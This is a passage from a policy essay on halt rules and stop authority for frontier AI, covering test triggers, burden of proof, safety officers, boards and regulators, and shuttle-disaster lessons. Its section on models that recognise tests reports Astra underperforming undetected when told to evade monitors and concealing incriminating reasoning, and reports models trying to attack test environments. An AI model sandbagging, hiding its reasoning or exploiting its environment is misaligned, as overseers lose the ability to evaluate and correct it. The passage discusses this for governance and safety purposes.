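*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the same difficulty among researchers asked about red lines for automated research, meaning limits that should bring a major response from developers or governments. Participants said that defining a threshold more precisely moves it further from the danger it is supposed to catch, which the study calls a specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line gets, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

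Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

They were divided on whether red lines would help. One former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another worried that a line would be drawn so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be of use. A researcher at a leading company expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Others doubted that anyone could verify or enforce compliance.

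Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI was doing, but only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. A developer can use both by reporting its test scores every month and stopping if they reach a certain level.

The study is better evidence of the arguments people make than of how common each opinion is. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one author developed the categories alone. Opinions may also have changed since the interviews, which took place before the events of 2026.

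In November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on AI capability, with perplexity as one of the measures, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is dangerous. But InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity stayed the same.

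A developer can reduce the specification problem by running several different tests and stopping if a model fails any of them, though each extra test adds false alarms. Going back to a vague threshold would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide what it meant for a particular model.

### When a company cannot show that the risk is low

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used before. The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for them with earlier models. It could no longer do so with Claude Opus 4, so it applied them without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

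In a small trial that Anthropic reported at launch, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. This evidence was suggestive, but writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory.

A larger trial that summer tested laboratory work directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted a series of tasks like those involved in producing a virus, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. Roughly four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task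 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

At the bottom of that range, AI lowered the novices' chances of success, and at the top it more than doubled them. The trial therefore did not show whether the models were dangerous or safe. It also tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out.

OpenAI went through a similar period with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that it had. A halt rule that required proof of danger would not have taken effect during those three and a half weeks.

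Anthropic's precaution in 2025 caused relatively little disruption because the company added safeguards and still released the model. Halting because of doubt is far more disruptive, so a developer needs to know how much doubt its tests will leave.

### What a test result can tell the developer

Suppose the invented developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 5% chance its model is dangerous, meaning that it can give a novice the help described in the scenario. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of safe ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 such models, the results would be as follows.

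| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe models | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All models | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 alarms come from dangerous models, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 19%. Five of the 765 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability to about 0.65%. If the developer allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a released model is dangerous, a pass would not be enough unless the test's sensitivity were raised to about 98.5%.

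That limit differs from the one on catastrophe that the developer considered earlier. A dangerous model would usually not cause a pandemic. If a dangerous model with weak filters has a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of a pandemic is about 0.19% after an alarm and 0.0065% after a pass. A pass now meets the 0.1% limit, and even the stricter 0.01% limit that the developer might set for each of ten releases a year. A 0.1% limit could therefore stop this launch or permit it if the rule doesn't specify which event the limit applies to.

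If a second test's errors are unrelated to those of the first, passing both lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.08%. But tests often fail for the same reason, such as testers not knowing how to get the model to perform at its best. If half of the dangerous models that passed the first test would pass any similar test, two passes leave the probability at about 0.43%, and further repetition does not help. The developer would do better to spend the money on a different kind of test.

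After an alarm on the first test and a pass on an independent second test, the chance of danger is still about 2.9%, more than four times as high as after a single pass. The developer should therefore keep counting the failed result.

All of these figures depend on knowing how often the test is wrong. A hospital can check a medical test on patients whose illness doctors later confirm. AI developers have few models they know to be dangerous, so they usually have to guess how sensitive their tests are and can guess too high.

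### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test would then be least sensitive for the models that are most important to detect. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and cites this as a reason it cannot guarantee it will always have a strong case against sabotage.

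OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI uses to monitor its models. The experiment shows that OpenAI's monitoring would probably miss some sandbagging if it happened, but it does not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord.

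Such experiments let a developer estimate how sensitive its tests are. The developer can take a model that has already shown a skill, instruct the model to hide it, and count how often the test still finds it. If the test catches only 60% of these attempts, the developer should not assume 90% sensitivity for a model that might be hiding something. At 60% sensitivity, a model that passes the test in the example still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, four times the chance at 90%.

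If a model is sandbagging (hiding its ability during tests), OpenAI's framework allows the company either to draw out the model's full ability anyway or to use a cautious upper estimate of it. The upper estimate is harder to dispute close to a launch. If a model scores 30% but researchers think it could be hiding up to 25 points of ability, the company treats the score as 55%. A trigger at 50% would then stop the release even though nobody had seen the model score that high.

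### Who has to prove what

In the example, the model is still probably safe after an alarm, with a 19% chance of being dangerous, and a pass does not show that the danger is negligible. The decision to launch therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. An alarm will not stop the launch if the safety team has to prove danger, and a pass will not be enough to allow it if the product team has to prove safety to within 0.1%.

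The developer can use the costs to decide where the burden of proof should lie. If releasing a dangerous model carries a 1% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, the expected loss is $100 billion. A four-week repair costs $1.2 billion. Assuming the repair removes the danger, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.2%.

An alarm leaves the chance far above that figure, so the developer should stop even though four in five alarms are false. A pass lowers the chance to 0.65%, so release is reasonable. Without a test, the chance is 5%, and the developer should wait. For this hazard, then, the developer needs positive but not perfect evidence of safety before releasing the model.

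If the worst outcome were $10 billion of damage, the burden would fall on the other side, because the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model would be only $100 million, far less than the cost of the delay.

Nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, because there are always more ways to use it than anyone can test. This is the usual objection to putting the burden on developers, since a rule that required proof would block every release. The rule therefore has to specify what evidence is sufficient, so that a product team can plan for it. For the invented developer, that might be a pass on two different tests, plus 200 hours in which outside testers fail to get round the filters.

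### Four kinds of trigger

So far the trigger has mostly been a model's capability. A developer can also act on an estimate of the risk, on something the model does, or on the lack of an adequate written argument that the model is safe.

| Trigger | Example of a condition that stops work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model produces working zero-day attacks on three of ten chosen systems | It can give a warning before anyone is harmed | It also stops models that nobody would misuse |
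| Estimated risk | The estimated chance of a catastrophe exceeds 0.1% a year | It concerns the harm itself | No agreed method produces the estimate |
| Observed behaviour | The model tries to disable its monitoring | The evidence is specific and hard to dismiss | Good behaviour in tests may not continue elsewhere |
| Written safety argument | Outside reviewers have not accepted the argument by the launch date | It puts the burden on the developer | A persuasive document can be wrong |

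A company that has chosen a risk limit could halt when its estimated risk exceeds that limit, but the risk from general-purpose AI is hard to estimate. Analysts would break a scenario into steps, such as someone attempting an attack, getting past the filters, making the pathogen and releasing it, and multiply the probabilities. American nuclear regulators first used this approach on a large scale in their 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues point out that it works when engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which they cannot yet do for general-purpose AI. Errors also multiply, so if each of four probabilities might be three times too high or too low, the result could be as much as 81 times too high or too low.

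Developers should not base a launch decision on an estimate that uncertain. It is more useful months earlier, when they are choosing the test score that will stop work. The yearly risk limit then guides their choice of score, and nobody has to calculate a probability of catastrophe just before launch.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A developer could reasonably halt over Sol's result. Astra's result is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of tests. A model that behaves well in all of 300 tests could still misbehave about 1% of the time, even assuming it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

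A behavioural trigger also has to separate serious acts from minor ones. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still received some. A rule that halted work at every flag would halt it constantly, so the developer needs to specify which acts trigger a halt, such as disabling a monitor or copying the model's weights.

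Written safety arguments, called safety cases, come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

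Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a safety case for AI usually relies on: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. For the biological hazard, the invented developer can no longer argue inability once its volunteers have done well, so it has to rely on its filters. The third argument does not help much when the danger comes from the user.

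Anthropic now builds its recommendations for the whole industry around such arguments. It says developers should make a "strong argument" for each threshold that the harm will not become significantly more likely. It chose this approach because it could not yet say in detail which tests or safeguards would be needed, and it concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. OpenAI says it introduced safety cases in 2026, but in September it still described fully rigorous ones as an "aspirational north star".

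A safety argument can cover dangers that no single score captures, so it partly solves the specification problem. But the company that wants to launch pays the people who write the argument, and they may look only for evidence that supports it. The developer can guard against this by requiring them to state in advance which findings would defeat the argument, and by giving the decision to reviewers who did not write it.

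### Which hazards can support a halt rule now

Cyberattacks have the best trigger of the hypothetical developer's four hazards. An exploit either works or does not, testers can try it on real software without hurting anyone, and other experts can repeat the result. A developer could already use the three-out-of-ten rule to stop a launch, but it would need new target systems for each model because a model may have learned about the old ones in training.

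A halt rule can also cover the risk that a model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons, provided the developer has to show that the model is safe. No one can safely test this by having people build a weapon, and the results of trials so far are ambiguous about how much models help. Safeguards are easier to test, because outside experts can spend a fixed number of hours trying to get round the filters and report whether they succeeded. The developer should therefore assume that a model is dangerous once it can no longer show otherwise, and launch only if the filters pass that test. Given the evidence from mid-February, it would not release the model on 1 March.

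One confirmed attempt by a developer's own model to disable monitoring or tamper with a successor's training should be enough to stop both internal use and release. Finding no such attempts should not be enough to proceed, given what Astra could conceal when researchers asked it to. The developer also needs an accepted safety argument that holds even if the model hides some of its abilities.

Automated research has the weakest trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted in June that no metrics yet existed for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are serious attempts, but they differ greatly and may be met only after the acceleration of AI research is well under way. A developer could use a cruder measure that takes effect earlier. Every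 three months, it could give its best model a random sample of its researchers' recent projects and have people grade the results without knowing who did the work. Once the model matched the researchers on half the projects, the developer would have to stop giving models more research work until outside reviewers accepted a written safety argument. Half is a guess, and the developer should expect to revise it. But the developer could still establish whether the reviewers had accepted the argument, even while nobody can say what pace of research is too fast.

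## Deciding who can order a stop

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt work without first getting permission. It can belong to any worker, a designated officer, the board or an outside regulator. The invented developer has named a safety officer to decide whether a trigger has occurred, and only its board can grant a waiver. But a tester may be the first to notice that the filters have failed, and a public official may hear of harm that the company has missed. People close to the work usually see a problem first, but they may have the most to fear from halting the work. Directors and regulators are freer to act, but they hear about problems later and depend on what others tell them.

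### Any worker

Some dangerous industries give everyone the authority to stop work. Under *Stop Work Authority*, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance for oil and gas workers, anyone may stop a job that looks unsafe, and should tell management if somebody discourages or penalises them for it.

On some oil wells, a worker can order a stop by issuing a card that shuts the operation down until the crew has reassessed the risk. JPT's *Managing Risk at Ground Level* (2013), written by an executive at the oilfield contractor Weatherford, describes a case in the Asia Pacific region. The well's operator wanted to hang 700 kg of equipment above engineers and a drilling crew for more than half an hour, from a winch that nobody had certified for the load. The drilling company raised concerns at the meeting before the job. Weatherford's field staff issued a card with their district manager's support,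 and the operator accepted it. This was a fairly easy stop, because the winch plainly lacked certification and a manager had already agreed.

Toyota made stopping its assembly line less disruptive. A worker who notices a fault can pull a cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader over. The line normally keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops unless the leader has dealt with the fault and cancelled the call. The worker needs only a suspicion to pull the cord, and many pulls never stop the line.

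The invented developer could copy this arrangement by letting any employee suspend a test, a training run or a launch step for one hour while a safety engineer investigates. At $300 million a week, even delaying the release by an hour would cost only about $1.8 million.

### What people do when work becomes unsafe

Companies usually support stop authority with written policies and training in how to challenge a superior. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) examines what people do in practice. Havinga spent three months at a water utility, where he interviewed managers and safety staff and then rode in the trucks with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all. He watched them repair leaks and burst mains and questioned them between jobs. The researchers counted every time a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so, whatever the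 reason.

Operators who worked alone routinely stopped work, handing over all or part of almost half their jobs to other crews. Their reasons were practical: the job needed more people or different tools, it would outlast the shift, or it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators did not regard these as safety decisions, although a larger or less tired crew is often safer. They did not have to justify a handover to the dispatchers, and new operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the work.

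Written procedures stopped far fewer jobs. Crews filled in checklists before hazardous tasks, and the utility expected them to cancel the work if they could not meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said a checklist they had completed that day contained something impossible. Some ticked these items and others left them blank or crossed them, but they did the work in much the same way.

Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, which was inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. The operator knew about the requirement without opening the checklist. Stopping made sense to him because the utility could arrange an observer, and a crew could then do the job more safely. When checklist items were impossible to meet, handing the job to another crew would not have protected anyone, because that crew would have faced the same conditions.

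An earlier focus-group study by Weber and colleagues (2018) found more value in written authority, because workers could cite the policy as their reason for stopping. Participants also mentioned job security and fear of how others would respond. The methods may explain some of the difference, since focus-group participants probably remember the difficult stops, while an observer in the truck also sees the easy ones.

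Havinga and colleagues studied one organisation, and many of the stops they counted had little to do with danger. Handing over a leaking pipe also costs much less than delaying a model, and even these crews felt pressure to continue when customers had no water or no other crew was free. The study therefore does not show that employees would readily stop a launch, but it suggests that they would find it easier if the company had prepared an alternative. The invented developer could have a limited release ready, so that a tester who finds a hole in the filters can recommend that release instead of no launch.

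A company can also discourage stops by the way it reviews them. H2Tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated* describes a high-risk plant whose written procedures let control-room operators order an emergency shutdown without approval. Operators confirmed that they had received and understood the training. When a runaway reaction rapidly raised the pressure and temperature, the control-room operator did not shut the process down. Flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring workers and damaging the plant.

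The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have made the decision, and that people had second-guessed earlier shutdowns. Reports on those shutdowns had described what operators could have done to keep the process running. Some had suggested disciplinary action, although the plant never took any.

The invented developer could easily repeat this mistake, because about four in five alarms from its biological test would be false. If managers judge each halt by whether the model turned out to be dangerous, an officer who follows the rule will look wrong most of the time. Managers should instead ask whether the evidence at the time showed that the trigger had occurred. If the test raises too many false alarms, the engineers can improve it without blaming whoever acted on the result.

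### A designated safety officer

A safety officer sees results from several teams and can take responsibility for a halt that is too expensive for a junior employee to order. The officer's authority matters most when the chief executive disagrees with the halt.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide on the report and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions about individual models, checking major contracts against the policy and settling how to interpret it. The duty to approve implies a power to refuse, but Anthropic has not specified what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can overrule or replace the officer, the officer is closer to an adviser than to someone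 who can order a stop.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, both must approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Anthropic would be relying on marginal risk if, for example, it argued that rivals' models already gave terrorists most of the same help. Every developer in a race can make that argument, so it makes sense to require approval from people who do not run the company.

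This check covers only part of what Anthropic releases. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve that analysis.

### Boards, and advice without a veto

At OpenAI, leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to the company's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, she confirmed that the committee could order further safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds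 would allow the release.

Google gives internal councils the power to approve releases. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body judged its safety case adequate. The framework listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, a responsibility council and a compliance council among the bodies that might review the company's response. Requiring a council's approval is a stronger check than requiring its advice, but a company that can choose which council to ask may choose a more lenient one.

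Critics of OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, objected that its safety group, like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, could advise but not veto. They said this wrongly treated decisions to go ahead and decisions to stop as alike.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, favours stopping. Under it, a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels stays unreleased until further safeguards reduce that risk. But leaders can reject the advisory group's warnings as easily as its approvals, and the two mistakes have very different consequences.

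The invented developer's figures show the size of the difference. Suppose again that 5% of its models are dangerous, that the expected loss from releasing one is $100 billion, and that a halt costs $1.2 billion. Suppose also that each reviewer approves 20% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted | Expected loss per launch from dangerous releases | Expected cost per launch of needless halts |
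|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | $1 billion | $114 million |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | $200 million | $217 million |
| 4 | 0.16% | 34% | $8 million | $392 million |

Giving a second reviewer a veto avoids $800 million of expected harm and adds about $100 million in needless delay. The benefit of going from two reviewers to four barely exceeds the cost. Real reviewers read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so extra vetoes would change less than the table suggests.

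The criticism is therefore right about this hazard, though it supports giving a veto to one or two parties rather than to everybody. A veto holder should also be able to block a release but not force one. OpenAI's board committee has that kind of power, but its directors depend on staff to tell them about a problem before they can act on it.

How a company organises its safety staff therefore matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The company told reporters that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Putting specialists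 under one head may speed up decisions, but the board would then need a way to hear from a specialist who disagrees with that person.

### Reporting channels and protection from retaliation

Employees who cannot order a stop, or are afraid to, need a way to report concerns. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so more people might notice a problem.

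The company promises to protect people from retaliation when they make a report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Another company, OpenAI, once used exit paperwork that put at risk the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI released former staff from those terms in May 2024, after the practice became public.

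California's Senate Bill 53 gives part of this protection legal force. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A contractor or sales employee who learned of the same danger would have to rely on other laws.

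Neither arrangement is fast enough for a launch. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports, and is notified promptly only after the company has substantiated a report that involves a material safety risk. Suppose a tester at the invented developer reports on 27 February that managers have ignored a failed filter test. An investigation could easily finish after the model's release on 1 March. The developer could instead delay the release for up to two days whenever someone credibly reports an undeclared trigger, which would limit the cost of a mistaken report to about $86 million.

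Legal protection also would not have reassured the control-room operator. The plant had never punished anyone for a shutdown, but the criticism in its reports was enough to make the operator reluctant to order one.

### An outside regulator

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless taxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV added the ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November and made it public on 17 November, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

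The DMV based the order on a finding of "imminent hazard to public safety", not a numerical limit. It cited repeated incursions into areas where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A low average crash rate did not settle the matter, because it is weak evidence of what the cars will do when they reach a road crew.

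Waymo had tried to fix the problem on its own authority. It paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The November incidents showed that the repairs had not been good enough. Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will decide whether freeway rides can resume.

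The ban covers driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state but not on ordinary streets. Waymo runs more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so a complete ban would have disrupted far more journeys. The company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Regulators can go further if a narrow order is not enough. Cruise, another driverless-car company, lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

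The DMV was able to act five days after the second incident because Waymo needs its permit to operate. Senate Bill 53 creates no such permit for AI models, so officials have none to restrict. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses.

Even a regulator that acts quickly may be too late to prevent the worst harms. The DMV could learn from incidents that hurt nobody, but there might be no clear sign that a model had helped start a pandemic until the pandemic had begun. To act in time, a regulator would need the developer's test results before release, staff who could interpret them, and the power to delay the release while they did so.

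### Stops that need no decision

A model can act faster than people can discuss what it is doing, so some stops should not wait for discussion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for training and testing is one attempt to avoid that wait. In OpenAI's wording, staff who cannot conclusively establish a false alarm "are expected to pause the activity". This leaves the action to people, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the pause as automatic.

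The rule still makes stopping the default, much as Toyota's cord does, because nobody has to prove that the model is doing something dangerous. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity, and the investigation can take another 30 minutes, so the activity could continue for about an hour.

Anthropic has a tool that can stop a task before anyone investigates. Nolan reported that it scans a model's actions, blocks any that look like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm usually ends only one task, so Anthropic can make the tool sensitive. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer Control Room cuts off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop and refuses all such requests if the system fails.

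Software can block a release until someone approves it, though it cannot judge whether a laboratory trial with volunteers was convincing. The invented developer could configure its launch system so that no model is published until the safety officer enters an approval. If the officer is still reading the test results on 1 March, the model stays unreleased without anyone having to confront the sales team.

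### Dividing the authority

Together, these powers could give the invented developer the following arrangement.

| Who or what stops the work | What stops | What is enough to stop it | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | One task or training job | A suspected attempt to get past security | A safety engineer clears it |
| Any employee | A test, a training run or a launch step | A reasonable suspicion | The hour ends, unless a safety engineer still has doubts |
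| Safety officer | Release, and internal use where the hazard calls for it | A trigger has occurred, or nobody can rule it out | The restart condition, or a written waiver from the board |
| Board | Any development or release | Its own judgement | The board's written decision |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | The legal standard | The regulator accepts the evidence |

The chief executive can also stop work, but cannot cancel the safety officer's halt. To keep the officer independent, only the board should be able to dismiss the officer or set their pay, and none of that pay should depend on a release date. The officer should also be able to speak to the directors without the chief executive present. A deputy needs the same powers, because the officer may be ill or travelling when a halt is needed.

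## Recognising when schedule and cost are overriding the rule

A company can give its safety officer every power described so far and still go two years without halting a launch. Managers usually weaken a safety rule rather than repeal it, by granting an exception, asking for stronger evidence of danger, or changing what the rule covers. Each step can look reasonable at the time. Official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles and an oil rig recorded such steps in detail.

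### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal.

NASA had a halt rule for these seals. In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint from an earlier flight and found that its main O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the 0.090-inch maximum in NASA's analysis, and had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, this meant the shuttle could not fly until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's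 last, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

The same person could impose the constraint and waive it. Mulloy testified that a constraint meant presenting the data before each flight and checking that the latest damage was within past experience, so in practice it had come to require a discussion rather than a halt. NASA's procedures required him to tell more senior managers about the constraint, but those managers did not know of it. Five days before the launch, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed, and Challenger flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver. An engineer at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, had proposed closing the problem while his colleagues were still looking for a solution. He told the commission that he did so because he was asked to.

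NASA had also come to accept more damage as it gained experience. In 1984 its managers accepted some erosion because they expected at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5%. When erosion on a later flight exceeded the prediction, managers blamed the way technicians had checked that joint for leaks, and NASA kept flying. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA took each safe landing as evidence that it could lower its standards a little.

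On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F at liftoff. They advised waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight, because cold rubber seals more slowly. On a conference call, a senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

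Lund explained in his testimony to the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its rocket was ready to fly. That evening, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they could not. The Commission noted that the officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

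Thiokol's engineers had a stronger case than the one they presented. Managers compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Even this evidence would not have proved that the joint would fail, since it had held on every earlier flight.

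Mulloy was right that the night before a launch is a bad time to invent a limit. But NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, and its managers treated the lack of one as permission to fly. A halt rule can prevent this by making the tested range the limit. If the hypothetical developer has tested its filters only in English and plans to release the model in forty languages, the rule should block release in the other thirty-nine until someone tests the filters in those languages.

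### Columbia

Seventeen years later, the shuttle Columbia was launching when a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to come off the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and staff gradually came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

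Large pieces came off a foam ramp near the point where the tank joined the shuttle. NASA had clear enough photographs of this area from 72 flights, and foam had come off on seven of them. After a 1992 flight, one NASA office closed the matter by calling the damage an accepted risk, meaning a danger that managers had decided to tolerate. Another office called it no safety issue. The two offices disagreed about whether there was any danger, but both let the next flight go ahead.

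When NASA managers classified damage as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had declared an anomaly for every earlier loss of ramp foam that they knew about. In October 2002, a piece about a foot long came off and dented part of a booster. NASA's photography specialists recommended declaring an anomaly, but the managers instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and report back by 5 December. The next shuttle was due to fly in November, and NASA later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well, so neither launch had to wait for the problem to be resolved.

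These managers were working toward a fixed date. The International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House would allow further expansion only if NASA met its schedule and budget. NASA promised to launch Node 2, the part that would complete the station's American core, by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. An independent task force warned of significant risk in the Node 2 schedule, but NASA's leaders dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. The board concluded that the goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike.

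Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quoted Admiral Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, as saying that every NASA manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. A company that asks only its executives whether a launch date is affecting safety should therefore expect them to say no.

### Deepwater Horizon

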